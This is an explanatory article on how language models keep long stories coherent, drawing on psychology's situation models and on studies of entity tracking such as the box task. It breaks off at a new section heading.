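# What long-range narrative coherence demands of language models and how to measure it

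## What a long story asks its reader and its writer to keep straight

Narrative coherence lets a reader join the parts of a story into one account of what happens and why. It is long-range when the parts are far apart, as when a character makes a promise in the second chapter and breaks it in the thirtieth. Psychologists have studied how people build such accounts since at least the 1970s. Computer scientists took up the subject later, out of a practical worry about language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can now take in most novels whole and write stories as long as a short novel.

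Most details in a long story never matter again, but a few matter a great deal three hundred pages later, and there is often little in the text to show which ones will.

### Cohesion, consistency and coherence

Linguists distinguish cohesion, consistency and coherence. Cohesion is the surface linking of sentences, as when a pronoun refers to a name, a connective such as "so" or "because" joins two clauses, or neighbouring sentences share vocabulary. Consistency is the absence of contradiction. Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023), in *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment*, take their definition of it from the linguist Tanya Reinhart, who requires each sentence to agree with all the sentences before it, so that all of them could be true in a single world. A novel of 10,000 sentences has about 50 million pairs to check, and some contradictions appear only when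 a reader combines three or four sentences. Coherence is the broader property of forming a connected account.

A text can have one of these properties and lack another. Maimon and Tsarfaty repeat an old example in which a speaker announces that his father is dead and adds, "That's why he has decided to smoke a pipe." The pronoun and connective make the lines cohesive, but they are inconsistent because a dead man can't decide anything. A text can also be consistent but incoherent. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Discourse Coherence*, borrow an example from the linguist Jerry Hobbs: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." Both sentences can be true, and "he" links them, but the second has no apparent relevance to the first. If the second sentence said that he had to attend a conference in Istanbul, it would explain the trip and the pair would be coherent.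 Jurafsky and Martin add that a reader may try to make sense of the spinach version by imagining, say, a shortage of spinach in France. Readers routinely supply missing links, which makes it hard to say exactly where a gap becomes a fault.

Coherence can also do without cohesion: "The river rose all night. The family ate breakfast on the roof." No pronoun, connective or repeated word joins these sentences, and nobody needs one. (Maimon and Tsarfaty would count the unspoken "so" as a link. The distinction is cleaner if cohesion covers only the words on the page.)

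A passage can be easy to follow and still contradict itself. "Marta, an only child, took the night train because her mother was ill. Her brother met her at the station." Reinhart would call this incoherent, since she requires a coherent text to be cohesive, consistent and relevant to its topic. That standard is reasonable for a paragraph but too strict for a novel, because one wrong eye colour on page 400 would make the whole book incoherent. It makes more sense to say that a contradiction reduces coherence, and to judge by how much according to how much of the story depends on the disputed fact.

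Reinhart's conditions capture something readers respond to. Maimon and Tsarfaty trained a model on five tasks that serve as proxies for these conditions, such as spotting an irrelevant sentence or putting shuffled sentences back in order. The model then matched people's five-point coherence ratings of machine-written stories 62% of the time, against 35% for the best earlier system. But those stories average about 150 tokens, or a little over a hundred words, so readers can still see almost everything they need.

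### The key in the river

An invented novel shows what changes as related events get further apart. In chapter 1 Ines, who cannot swim, locks her father's unread letter in a tin box. In chapter 3 she gives the only key to Tomas. In chapter 7 Tomas drops the key in the river and tells no one. In chapter 20 Ines opens the box with that key.

The scene in chapter 20 might read, "Ines turned the key and lifted the lid. Her father's letter lay where she had left it." These sentences have local coherence, which means they fit with the sentence or two before them. But they lack global coherence, which means fitting with material read long before, because the key is at the bottom of a river. A passage can also be globally coherent while seeming to lack local coherence, as in "Ines slid the tin box back under her bed. Upstream, the drought had entered its third month." The second sentence has no visible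 connection to the first, but its relevance will become clear if the water falls far enough to expose the key.

The psychologist Isabelle Tapiero makes a similar distinction between local coherence, which organises adjacent clauses, and global coherence, which arises when a reader relates those local pieces to each other in larger units. Psychologists have long disputed how much global coherence ordinary readers look for. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, held that readers try for coherence at both levels and want to know why the story mentions each event. On the rival "minimalist" theory, as Tapiero describes it, readers make global inferences only when local coherence fails. Local coherence holds when Ines turns the key, so a minimalist reader could read on without connecting that event to the rest of the story.

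The slip looks like a single mistake about a single object. Laid out by chapter, it involves rather more.

| | After chapter 1 | After chapter 3 | After chapter 7 | In chapter 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the key is | With Ines | With Tomas | In the river | In Ines's hand |
| Where Ines believes it is | With her | With Tomas | With Tomas | In her hand |
| What the reader is waiting for | The letter's contents | The letter's contents | The letter's contents, and the moment Tomas's secret comes out | The letter appears; the secret never comes up |

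The state of an object is wrong, because the key has moved between chapters 7 and 20. A cause is also missing, because no event in between moves it. A character's knowledge is wrong too. Ines last believed that Tomas had the key, so she should ask him for it, and he would then have to confess or lie. Finally, the story leaves a thread open. Readers will expect Tomas's secret from chapter 7 to have consequences, and the scene with the box misses the best opportunity for them.

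The scene in chapter 20 is an error only because readers assume that things stay where the story left them until something moves them. Without that assumption there is no logical contradiction, since a key can be recovered from a river and no sentence in the novel denies that this one was. With it, chapter 7 also establishes where the key is in chapter 20, and the scene conflicts with that. This is what editors and readers ordinarily mean by a continuity error. The other details rule out the easy explanations, since Ines cannot have dived for the key, there was no spare, and with Tomas silent she had no reason to send anyone to look.

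One added sentence, anywhere between chapters 8 and 19, could repair all of it: "In August the river ran so low that Ines, crossing on foot, found the key in the mud and understood what Tomas had kept from her." Ines can now recover the key without swimming, she knows what she needs to know, and the secret is out. A lazier repair, "By autumn the key was back in Ines's drawer," would make the story consistent by removing the conflict over where the key is. But the story would still be incoherent, because no reader could say how the key got there.

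A novelist may also withhold the explanation on purpose. If chapter 22 reveals that Tomas went back one night with a magnet and slipped the key into Ines's coat, then the inconsistency in chapter 20 was a puzzle, and the attentive reader was right to be bothered by it. Someone who stops at chapter 20 cannot tell whether it is a mistake or a set-up, which complicates any attempt to count errors in an unfinished story.

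### How a language model reads and writes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token can be a single character, a whole word or a piece of a long word, and 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 words of English.

Training starts with prediction. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure: the model predicts a token from the tokens before it, the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually occurred, and the error serves to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers then usually train the model further for more specific work. To write, the model runs the same prediction in a loop. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it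 to the text, and the model computes again from the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one factor per token:

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The part after each bar is the text so far, and long-range coherence depends on how the model uses it. Suppose a model is writing chapter 20 and has just written "Ines opened the box with the". In ordinary English, "key" is the obvious next word, and only a sentence thirteen chapters earlier makes "hammer" the better choice. Any writer, human or model, who relied on the last paragraph alone would write "key", and the prose would still read smoothly.

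The model draws on the distant sentence through attention. At each position it scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. It repeats this across a stack of layers. Distance alone is no barrier, so the river in chapter 7 is in principle as reachable as the previous line. But since the weights add up to one, a dozen tokens about a river share that total with several hundred thousand others. Not every layer reaches all the way back, either. Gemma 4 31B, one of the models tested in *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), interleaves layers that span the whole text with layers that cover only a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words.

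The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. A model may be able to recount the plot of *War and Peace* from training alone, but Ines and Tomas are new characters, so its only information about them is the text it has been given. Everything in a request, including instructions, documents and earlier conversation, takes up room in the window, as does the model's reply.

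A model often begins its reply with "reasoning" text, in which it works through the problem before answering. It predicts this text token by token, like the rest of the reply, and those tokens also count towards the window. Reasoning can help the model keep track of a story's details. If it writes "key: in the river since chapter 7" in its reasoning, attention can draw on that nearby note as well as the distant sentence in the story.

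Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is command of a language's grammar and word meanings, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. In functional competence they include tracking objects, agents and events as a narrative unfolds. In 2024 they judged models to be close to human level in formal English and patchy in the functional skills. Developers have long since replaced those models, but the distinction still applies. Ines's scene with the key is in faultless English, so a judge can't tell from its fluency whether the key should be there.

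### Whether a novel fits

According to Google's *Long context*, much of the practical limitation of language models used to come from context windows too small for certain tasks. Belcak and colleagues compare the lengths of well-known books with the windows of recent models, though they go on to argue that models can mostly manage without long windows. They convert words to tokens at about 1.33 tokens per word, but models differ in how finely they split text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page from September 2026, puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 words for its newer models, or about 1.8 tokens per word. The table gives both rates.

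| Work | Words | Tokens at 1.33 per word | Tokens at 1.8 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 27,000 | 37,000 | 49,000 |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 48,000 | 64,000 | 86,000 |
| *Great Expectations* | 184,000 | 245,000 | 331,000 |
| *The Lord of the Rings* | 481,000 | 640,000 | 867,000 |
| *War and Peace* | 566,000 | 753,000 | 1,020,000 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens, too small to hold *Great Expectations*. Several 2026 models accept about a million tokens, including GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Belcak and colleagues, and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's reference page for GPT-6 Astra lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000. *War and Peace* fits in a million-token window at the lower rate of tokens per word and slightly exceeds it at the higher rate. Nearly every other novel fits easily.

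Models can write less in one request than they can read. GPT-6 Astra and the million-token Claude models produce at most 128,000 tokens in an ordinary request, or between 71,000 and 96,000 words depending on how many tokens each word takes. For Claude, any reasoning text counts toward that limit. This is enough for *The Great Gatsby* but well short of *Great Expectations*. A model therefore has to write a long novel in instalments, starting each one from the earlier chapters or a summary of them.

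So most novels will fit in the context window, and the open question is what a model does with the text. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect it calls "context rot". But catching the slip in chapter 20 as a reader, or avoiding it as a writer, takes more than recall. Both have to model the situation, which means holding a picture of the events apart from the sentences that describe them. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) report that many researchers regard building that picture as much the same thing as understanding a text. Readers and writers also have to track the entities in the picture, so that the key moves from Ines to Tomas to the river, and link causes by asking what could have brought it back. Noticing the conflict is a further step, since a person can know both facts and never compare them. All of this relies on remembering chapter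 7 at the moment when it matters. The writer also has to plan, because after sending the only key to the bottom of a river in chapter 7, they need some idea of how Ines will get at the letter.

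## Situation models: the reader's picture of the story world

Someone who has just finished chapter 7 of the Ines novel can tell a friend that Tomas has lost the key and is hiding the loss, but probably couldn't repeat a single sentence of the chapter. They are drawing on what psychologists call a situation model. In *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) define it as an integrated mental representation of a described state of affairs. They write that until the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists thought that understanding a text meant building and retrieving a representation of the text itself. Two 1983 books changed that, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch.

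Van Dijk and Kintsch did not throw out the representation of the text. They put the situation model alongside it, which gives three levels:

- The surface code holds the exact words and their grammar.
- The textbase holds the propositions, meaning the claims that the text makes in whatever words.
- The situation model holds the state of affairs itself, including whatever the reader adds from general knowledge or from earlier pages.

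Changing "Tomas dropped the key in the river" to "Tomas let the key fall into the river" alters the surface code but leaves the textbase mostly unchanged. With either sentence, a reader who remembers that there was only one key can infer that Ines can no longer open her box. That inference is part of the reader's situation model, since it isn't stated in either sentence.

A situation model also differs from a schema, which is general knowledge of how some type of situation usually goes. A restaurant schema includes a menu, a waiter and a bill, while a situation model represents one particular lunch, with specific people on a specific day. Readers use schemas to build situation models, so when a novel mentions a locked tin box, they draw on what they already know about locks.

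Some tasks, such as proofreading, don't require a situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky describe an experiment by Singer and Halldorson in which people read that Terry was unhappy with his dental health or, in another version, his dental bill, and phoned the dentist. Ordinary readers answered a question about dentists' appointments faster after the dental health version, which suggests they had worked out why he was calling. People told to proofread showed no such difference.

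### The evidence from memory and reading times

*Sentence memory* (Bransford, Barclay and Franks, 1972) reports the classic demonstration. Some participants heard "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." Others heard a version in which the turtles rested beside the log. In a later recognition test, both groups were given a new sentence in which the fish swam beneath "it" instead of "them". People who had heard that the turtles were on the log often claimed to have heard the new sentence before, while those who had heard "beside" rarely did.

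In both cases a single pronoun changes, and the propositions change in the same way, but the effect on the scene differs. If the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so the old and new sentences describe the same scene. If the turtles are beside the log, the new sentence puts the fish in a different place. The participants seem to have remembered the scene but not the pronoun. However, an online atlas of replications lists only one attempt to repeat the work of Bransford and colleagues, a Bulgarian study by Rachev (2025), which found no significant effect of this kind. The atlas classifies that outcome as uninformative, so it neither overturns nor supports the original result.

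Later experiments found evidence that readers use a situation model as they read. Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987), in *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension*, wrote pairs of stories with equivalent propositions. In one version John put on his sweatshirt before going jogging, and in the other he took it off. The stories then followed John, calling him "he", without mentioning the sweatshirt again. Two sentences later, readers saw the word "sweatshirt" and had to say whether it had occurred in the story. They answered more slowly if John had left it behind. In a further experiment, readers were also slower in that version to read a sentence that referred back to the sweatshirt. The word was equally far back in both versions, so the difference came from whether John still had the sweatshirt with him.

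Other researchers had people memorise the map of a building and then read about someone walking through it. Zwaan and Radvansky report that readers judged pairs of objects fastest when the objects were in the character's current room, and more slowly when they were in the room the character had just left. *Mental models in narrative comprehension* (1990) describes the same gradient, with readers getting less help in answering questions about objects further from the character. Places that a character has recently visited or imagines also stay active in readers' minds for several seconds. However, these readers had studied a map first, and Zwaan and Radvansky saw no strong evidence that people track layouts in ordinary reading.

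Time has a similar effect, and readers seem to track it without prompting. In a 1996 experiment, summarised in a blog post by Zwaan (2013), people read stories in which the next event came "a moment later" or "an hour later". They took longer to read "an hour later", and afterwards had poorer access to what had happened before it. Events separated by an hour were also more weakly connected in long-term memory.

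The design included a third interval, "a day later", to settle an earlier dispute. Previous work had compared gaps of ten minutes and six hours in a story about a cinema. After six hours the characters have presumably gone home, so the scene changed along with the time. Zwaan's stories were about events such as a reception, which can easily last another hour but not another day. If only a change of scene mattered, a gap of an hour should have had the same effect as a gap of a moment, but in the test of access it had the same effect as a gap of a day. Readers apparently assume that each event directly follows the last, and any real gap makes the earlier event harder to access.

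A study by Carreiras and colleagues, which Zwaan and Radvansky also review, shows this using only verb tense. Participants read that a character, Marta, either works as an economist now or worked as one in the past. One to three sentences later, they recognised the word "economist" faster if she still did the job. This matters for long fiction because a recently mentioned fact can still be remote in the story. Conversely, a fact from three hundred pages ago should remain accessible if it is still true and still matters. But these experiments used passages of a few lines, so they don't show how readers keep track of a whole novel.

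### Five things to check at each event

Zwaan, Langston and Graesser turned findings like these into a general account, the event-indexing model, in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995). On this account a story's events are the units from which a reader builds a situation model, and the reader files each event under five dimensions:

- time: does it happen in the same stretch of time as what came before?
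- space: does it happen in the same place?
- protagonist: does it involve people or objects already in the story?
- causation: did something earlier bring it about?
- intention: does it serve a goal that some character already has?

The more of these an event shares with the story so far, the more easily the reader can fit it in. The original test was a clustering task with verbs from simple stories, and the results strongly supported the model.

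Zwaan and Radvansky propose that a reader builds a "current model" of the event in each clause while reading it, then links it to the "integrated model" of everything so far, a step they call updating. The "complete model" is what remains in long-term memory at the end of the story. Their example begins with Peter taking the elevator to the fifth floor and going to talk to his professor. At the second event, the reader matches "he" to Peter, records a goal, adds the professor as a new person and, because the sentence signals no change of time or place, assumes there has been none. When Peter knocks and the professor looks up, the reader adds a causal link.

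No one could keep a whole novel in mind while doing this. Zwaan and Radvansky suggest that the integrated model sits in long-term memory and that working memory holds only a few cues pointing to the parts likely to be needed. For time, that is the most recent event, and for intention, it is any goal a character has not yet reached, however long ago the story introduced it. If Peter stops to chat with a fellow student on the way, the reader keeps his errand in mind. Consistent with this, experiments show that readers have better access to a character's unmet goals than to goals already achieved.

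Ines locking the letter in the box is the novel's first event, so there is no earlier event to compare it with. Each later event can be checked in turn.

| | Chapter 3: Ines gives Tomas the only key | Chapter 7: Tomas drops it in the river and tells no one | Chapter 20: Ines opens the box with that key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Later | Later | Later |
| Space | Not stated | New: the river | Familiar: wherever the box is |
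| Protagonist | Ines continues, Tomas joins | Tomas and the key continue | Ines, the box and the key return |
| Causation | She can give it away because she has it | He can drop it because she gave it to him | Nothing explains how she has it |
| Intention | Unstated; perhaps to keep herself from the letter | New: to hide the loss | Familiar: to get at the letter |

The first version of the event-indexing model gave all five dimensions equal weight, so an event's fit was in effect a score from zero to five. Chapter 7 connects with the earlier story on two dimensions, protagonist and causation, while chapter 20 connects on three, so the impossible event in chapter 20 fits better than the possible one in chapter 7. Zwaan and Radvansky later called equal weighting simplistic. They argued that causes and goals form the backbone of a story, with time close behind because an effect can't precede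 its cause. They considered space the least certain dimension, although one experiment found that readers do keep track of a pushpin's location if someone might step on it.

Weighting causes more heavily would lower chapter 20's score, but the scene might not look wrong, because it also satisfies a goal the reader has been waiting on since the opening chapter. Many good events have causes that the novelist reveals later. The model was designed to predict how easily a reader takes in an event, which can be easy even when the event is an error.

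Readers may be even more likely to overlook an inconsistency when they want a particular outcome. *Readers' reality-driven and plot-driven analyses in narrative comprehension* (2002) reports experiments in which people judged what characters could plausibly have done after a gap of a minute or an hour. People took account of what each gap allowed, but their preferences about the plot also influenced their judgements and reading times. A reader who has waited nineteen chapters for that letter may therefore overlook the problem with the key.

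The five dimensions also leave out what characters believe. The story depends on Ines believing that Tomas still has the key, but none of the dimensions covers this, since intention includes only what characters want. Zwaan and Radvansky do leave room for further dimensions. They include objects under "protagonist", but in 1998 they knew of no research on how readers update an object's characteristics when these change.

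### Where readers divide a story

Readers divide a story into episodes, a process psychologists call event segmentation. The linguist Wallace Chafe suggested in 1979 that an episode boundary is strongest where the place, the characters and the course of events all change together. *Temporal changes as event boundaries* (2005) reports four experiments suggesting that a jump in time alone is enough for readers to perceive a boundary. After such a jump, readers were slower and less accurate at retrieving what had come before it.

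A reader might update the model at such a point in two ways, which *Starting from scratch and building brick by brick in comprehension* calls incremental and global. An incremental update changes one dimension and keeps the rest, as when Tomas walks from the house to the river. In a global update, the reader abandons the old model and starts a new one, as when the story jumps to "Six years later, in Lisbon". A global update saves effort, but the reader may lose the few old facts that the story will need later.

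Event boundaries also affect memory. Smith, Kurby and Bailey (2023), in *Events shape long-term memory for story information*, found that people bind information from the same event more tightly than information from different events. A reader therefore probably remembers the lost key together with the river and Tomas's silence, and the tin box together with the letter and the father. Chapter 20 mentions the box and the letter, which gives the reader good reason to think of chapter 1 but very little reason to think of chapter 7.

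A language model does not have to set aside earlier details to make room for new ones, but a phrase like "an hour later" in a novel may still change which details it treats as relevant.

### What would count as a situation model in a language model

The turtle experiment suggests a behavioural criterion for language models: a model's answers and continuations should follow the situation a text describes. They should change when altering one word changes the situation, but not when the situation stays the same. For example, replacing "on" with "beside" should change the answers to some questions about the fish, while replacing "dropped" with "let fall" should not change the answer to any question about the key.

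A stricter, internal criterion requires that a pattern in the model's activations represent the state of affairs in the story, that this pattern change as the story changes things, and that the model use it. Testing the last condition requires an intervention, in which a researcher alters the pattern and checks that the model's output changes to match. A probe that reads an object's location from the activations shows that the information is there, but the model might not be using it.

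Psychologists have mostly had to infer people's situation models from reaction times and memory errors. With an open language model, a researcher can inspect the internal states directly and rerun the same sentence as often as needed with one of them changed. The internal criterion is therefore stricter than anything in the human evidence above, and it would be odd to conclude that a language model lacks a situation model only because nobody has yet met that criterion.

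In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) ran behavioural tests of seven models on verb aspect, the difference between "Lena ran down the stairs" and "Lena was running down the stairs". Only the first implies that she reached the bottom. They used 16 short stories from earlier research with people, each in both versions, and 30 variants of every prompt so that no result would depend on one phrasing. After each story, the model judged a statement such as "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs".

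| Verb in the story | Statement | Answer the grammar supports | Models giving it | People giving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ran" | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| "ran" | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| "was running" | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| "was running" | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

The models matched people on completed actions but did far worse on unfinished ones, mostly treating Lena as having arrived. Their answers shifted, in no consistent direction, when the researchers presented the sentence without its story. The unfinished form also affects how readers explain later events. In another story, Rob either "washed" or "was washing" the dishes, Alisha starts arranging flowers in a special vase, and some sentences later there is a loud noise. If Rob "was washing" the dishes, human readers still consider the washing a possible cause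 of the noise. According to de Langis and colleagues, many of the models had trouble with such causal inferences.

The 18% is less damning than it looks. A reader who assumes that Lena reached the bottom of the stairs at some point in the story has not obviously misunderstood it, and the table suggests that quite a few people assumed this. The evidence against the models is the gap between their results and people's on the same stories. All seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still a good test of the behavioural criterion, because a small change in grammar produces a real change in the situation.

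*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at the internal criterion. It used pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available". "He" refers to Paul in the first sentence and George in the second, and grammar alone doesn't determine which. The reader has to know what happens when one person phones another. The largest version of ALBERT, a small open model, got both sentences right in 31.5% of 200 such pairs. GPT-4 did so in 51%, or 67% when it reasoned in writing first, and people did so in 94%.

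Then they intervened. They ran ALBERT on both sentences and, at one word and one layer, replaced its internal state for the first sentence with its state for the second. To measure the effect they compared the model's preference for the right name before and after:

y = P(right name) / P(wrong name), and effect = y before the swap / y after it

An effect well above 1 means that the state they removed had been helping the model reach the right answer. In the early layers, only a swap at the deciding word ("successful" or "available") had much effect. Swaps at other words began to matter from about the sixth or seventh layer, and swaps at the two names from the ninth. In one example, the other words were "tried to call" and the comma after it. So information from the deciding word seems to spread through the description of the phone call before it determines who "he" is. When the two sentences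 ended in synonyms, swapping had no effect. When grammar alone could identify whom the pronoun referred to, as in "They tried to call George but … weren't", the information took a more direct path from the verb to the pronoun.

Yamakoshi and colleagues write that a model that answers such pairs correctly "can be said to behave as if it has a situation model". They distinguish this from the stronger claim that it builds the same kind of situation model as people do. Their intervention provides some evidence beyond behaviour, since it locates states that the model uses. But the situation is one phone call described in one sentence, so the model never has to update it.

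In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched three small open models for components whose activity rose and fell with ratings of how story-like a passage was. The passages were typically about a hundred words long and were rated for agency (characters who act and feel), event sequencing and world building. The clearest such components were "features", recurring patterns that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, had picked out of the model's activations. The researchers found 1,211 such features in Llama 3.1 8B.

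Switching these features off made Llama worse at predicting text, with larger losses on more story-like text. Its own stories also became less story-like, with ratings falling by between 1.0 and 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Switching off the same number of random features lowered ratings by about a tenth of a point or less. Without the features tied to agency, Llama responded to a request for a story about repairing a bicycle with repair instructions. The agency features also mattered more to the order of events than the event features did, while the world-building features had the weakest effects and no special influence on world building. Llama also got worse at choosing the right ending for four-sentence stories in English, by about six percentage points more than when random features were switched off, with no comparable loss on school science questions.

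These are real interventions with sizeable effects, but they concern a schema more than a situation model. A feature that is active whenever characters do things in sequence can help keep the text reading like a story, but it doesn't encode whether the key is in Tomas's pocket or the river. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the features also respond to punctuation and sentence endings. To meet the internal criterion, someone would have to find the internal state that encodes the key's location, change it from the river to Tomas's pocket, and show that the model then writes a different chapter 20.

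### Is tracking a situation separate from knowing a language?

Mahowald and colleagues think there is reason to expect trouble here because, they argue, situation tracking in people isn't part of the language system. Brain imaging suggests that the areas specialised for language do not follow structure beyond the clause. A different set of areas, the default network, appears to connect meaning over longer stretches, even in stories without words. People who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still play chess, reason about cause and effect and handle complicated social situations.

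Studies of ordinary comprehension support the same conclusion. In one that Zwaan and Radvansky describe, students received stories as text, speech and pictures. Their scores for text correlated at 0.92 with those for speech and at 0.82 with those for pictures, which is hard to explain if following a story is mainly a skill with words. In another study, third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little recalled 42%. The younger children had a better understanding of what was happening in the match, even though the older ones were presumably better readers.

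Mahowald and colleagues conclude from this that learning to predict words will give a model command of a language but not necessarily the ability to follow a situation. One symptom they cite is output like "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." They expect that, to use language as people do, a model will need something like the brain's division of labour. Developers might build this in by attaching a separate memory or reasoning module, or it might emerge within a single network during training.

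An older paper helps show where this argument is vulnerable. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) treats language as one part of a system for understanding situations, in which words, sights and memories constrain each other from the start. McClelland and his colleagues shared the worry about models that learn from text alone, but one of their examples weakens the case for it. John leaves some beer in a cooler and goes to play volleyball. If somebody takes the beer while he is playing, he comes back to find that the beer is "gone". If somebody takes the ice instead, he finds that the beer is "warm". Any amount of text may come between the theft and that final word, so a program has to keep track of what happened to the cooler to predict the word well. Prediction itself therefore rewards situation tracking.

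A division of labour in the brain also doesn't mean that a machine must have one. Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system built differently could behave in the same way, and that a model trained only on language could in principle acquire much of the skill. Some separation may still emerge in training. In ALBERT, clues from grammar and from the situation took partly different routes, and in Llama the loss of the story features reduced performance on story endings but not on the science questions. Both results come from small models and short texts, so they are suggestive at best.

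The brain evidence supports the warning against judging a model by its prose, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking that a language model can't have a situation model. The beer example gives a more specific reason for doubt. Prediction rewards tracking a fact only where the fact changes which words come next. The fact about the beer does this within a few sentences, whereas the fact that a key is in a river does it only once, thirteen chapters later, and in most novels such a fact never does.

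## Tracking characters and objects as they change

Entity tracking means keeping the state of each person and object up to date as a text changes it. A reader needs it to know in chapter 20 that a key dropped in a river earlier in the story is still there. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, use a recipe to separate entity tracking from the skills it depends on. The cook puts eggs, sugar, flour and baking powder in a bowl, mixes them into "a light batter" and checks that "the final batter" has no lumps. A reader must recognize that "a bowl" introduces a new object while "the final batter" doesn't, and that "a light batter" and "the final batter" refer to the same thing, which linguists call coreference. Entity tracking is following what happens to the eggs, which end up in the bowl as part of the batter.

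Researchers also use the term "binding" for connecting a property with the right owner when nothing changes. "Ines has the letter and Tomas has the key" requires only binding. If the story adds "He dropped it in the river", the reader needs coreference to work out what "he" and "it" refer to, and tracking to see that Tomas no longer has the key. A model can be good at binding but bad at tracking.

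### Things that a sentence never introduced

A noun in a story doesn't always introduce something that later sentences can refer to. "Arthur owns a dog" introduces a dog, and the next sentence can call it "it". "Arthur doesn't own a dog" introduces no dog, so it would be odd to add that it follows him everywhere. The linguist Lauri Karttunen worked out many such patterns in the 1970s, and used the term "discourse referents" for the things that a text has introduced. Phrases like "failed to", "doubts that" and "wants to" usually block a new referent in the same way, and they are common in novels because characters often want things and fail to get them.

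*When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (Schuster and Linzen, 2022) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on sentences such as "Mary found a shirt at the store but she didn't find a hat." It compared the probabilities each model gave to "The shirt is blue" and "The hat is blue", then swapped the nouns and moved the negation to make four versions. People chose the sensible continuation nearly every time. GPT-3 did better than chance but was unreliable across the four versions. In 52% of cases, the smallest GPT-2 preferred the same continuation in all four versions, regardless of which item Mary had found.

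The two largest models also wrote their own continuations, and more than a fifth of these referred back to something that didn't exist. After a sentence in which Chris failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote "The bag is not stuffed." Human readers aren't always strict about this either, and many accepted "It is very noisy at night" after a speaker doubted that Carla had got a pet rat, presumably because they took the noise as the reason for the doubt.

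### The box task

Some of the early evidence that models track entities came from their activations. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) trained probes on the activations of two small models, BART and T5, as the models processed descriptions of beakers of coloured liquid and logs of text adventure games. In one example, a player takes a key from a chest, which leaves the chest empty, although no sentence mentions that. The probes gave the right contents for about 75% of the beakers. Altering the activations also changed the models' output in predictable ways.

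Kim and Schuster reanalysed the beaker result and found that 62.7% of the beakers still held their original contents. Another 24.9% had ended up empty, which a model could infer from a word like "drain" alone. On the remaining 12.4%, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time. The result therefore provides very little evidence that BART and T5 combined a starting state with later changes.

Kim and Schuster designed the box task to remove these shortcuts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes up to twelve operations, and breaks off partway through a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". An operation puts an object into a box, removes one or moves one to another box. The model has to name exactly the right objects, in any order. The objects are ordinary nouns in random places, so it doesn't help to know that eggs often end up in bowls. A small version with three boxes looks like this:

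| | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | apple | rope | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | rope, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | rope, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | nothing | rope, watch, apple | clock |

GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents, which is the right answer for any box that no operation has changed. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned alongside the box. Its accuracy fell as a box went through more changes, but after seven changes the model still named the exact contents more than a quarter of the time. Kim and Schuster accept that few people could remember the contents of seven boxes, but they had no trouble with the task themselves when they could refer to the text, as a model always can.

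Unlike GPT-3, the GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of computer code. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested whether this made the difference by comparing open models with versions of them trained further on code. The extra code clearly helped the larger Llama 2 models and DeepSeek's model, but helped the smallest Llama 2 and Gemma only a little. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, though this comparison is weaker because some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code. The best model they tested, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama trained further to follow instructions, was right about 64.9% of the boxes whose contents had changed. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama was right about 4.3% of those boxes and 97.9% of the boxes whose contents had not changed.

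Kim and Schuster suggest that training on code helps models track characters and objects because programmers have to keep track of variables. The right next line of a program often depends on a variable's current value, so a model needs to track changes far more often to predict code than to predict a novel.

### Running updates or gathering on demand

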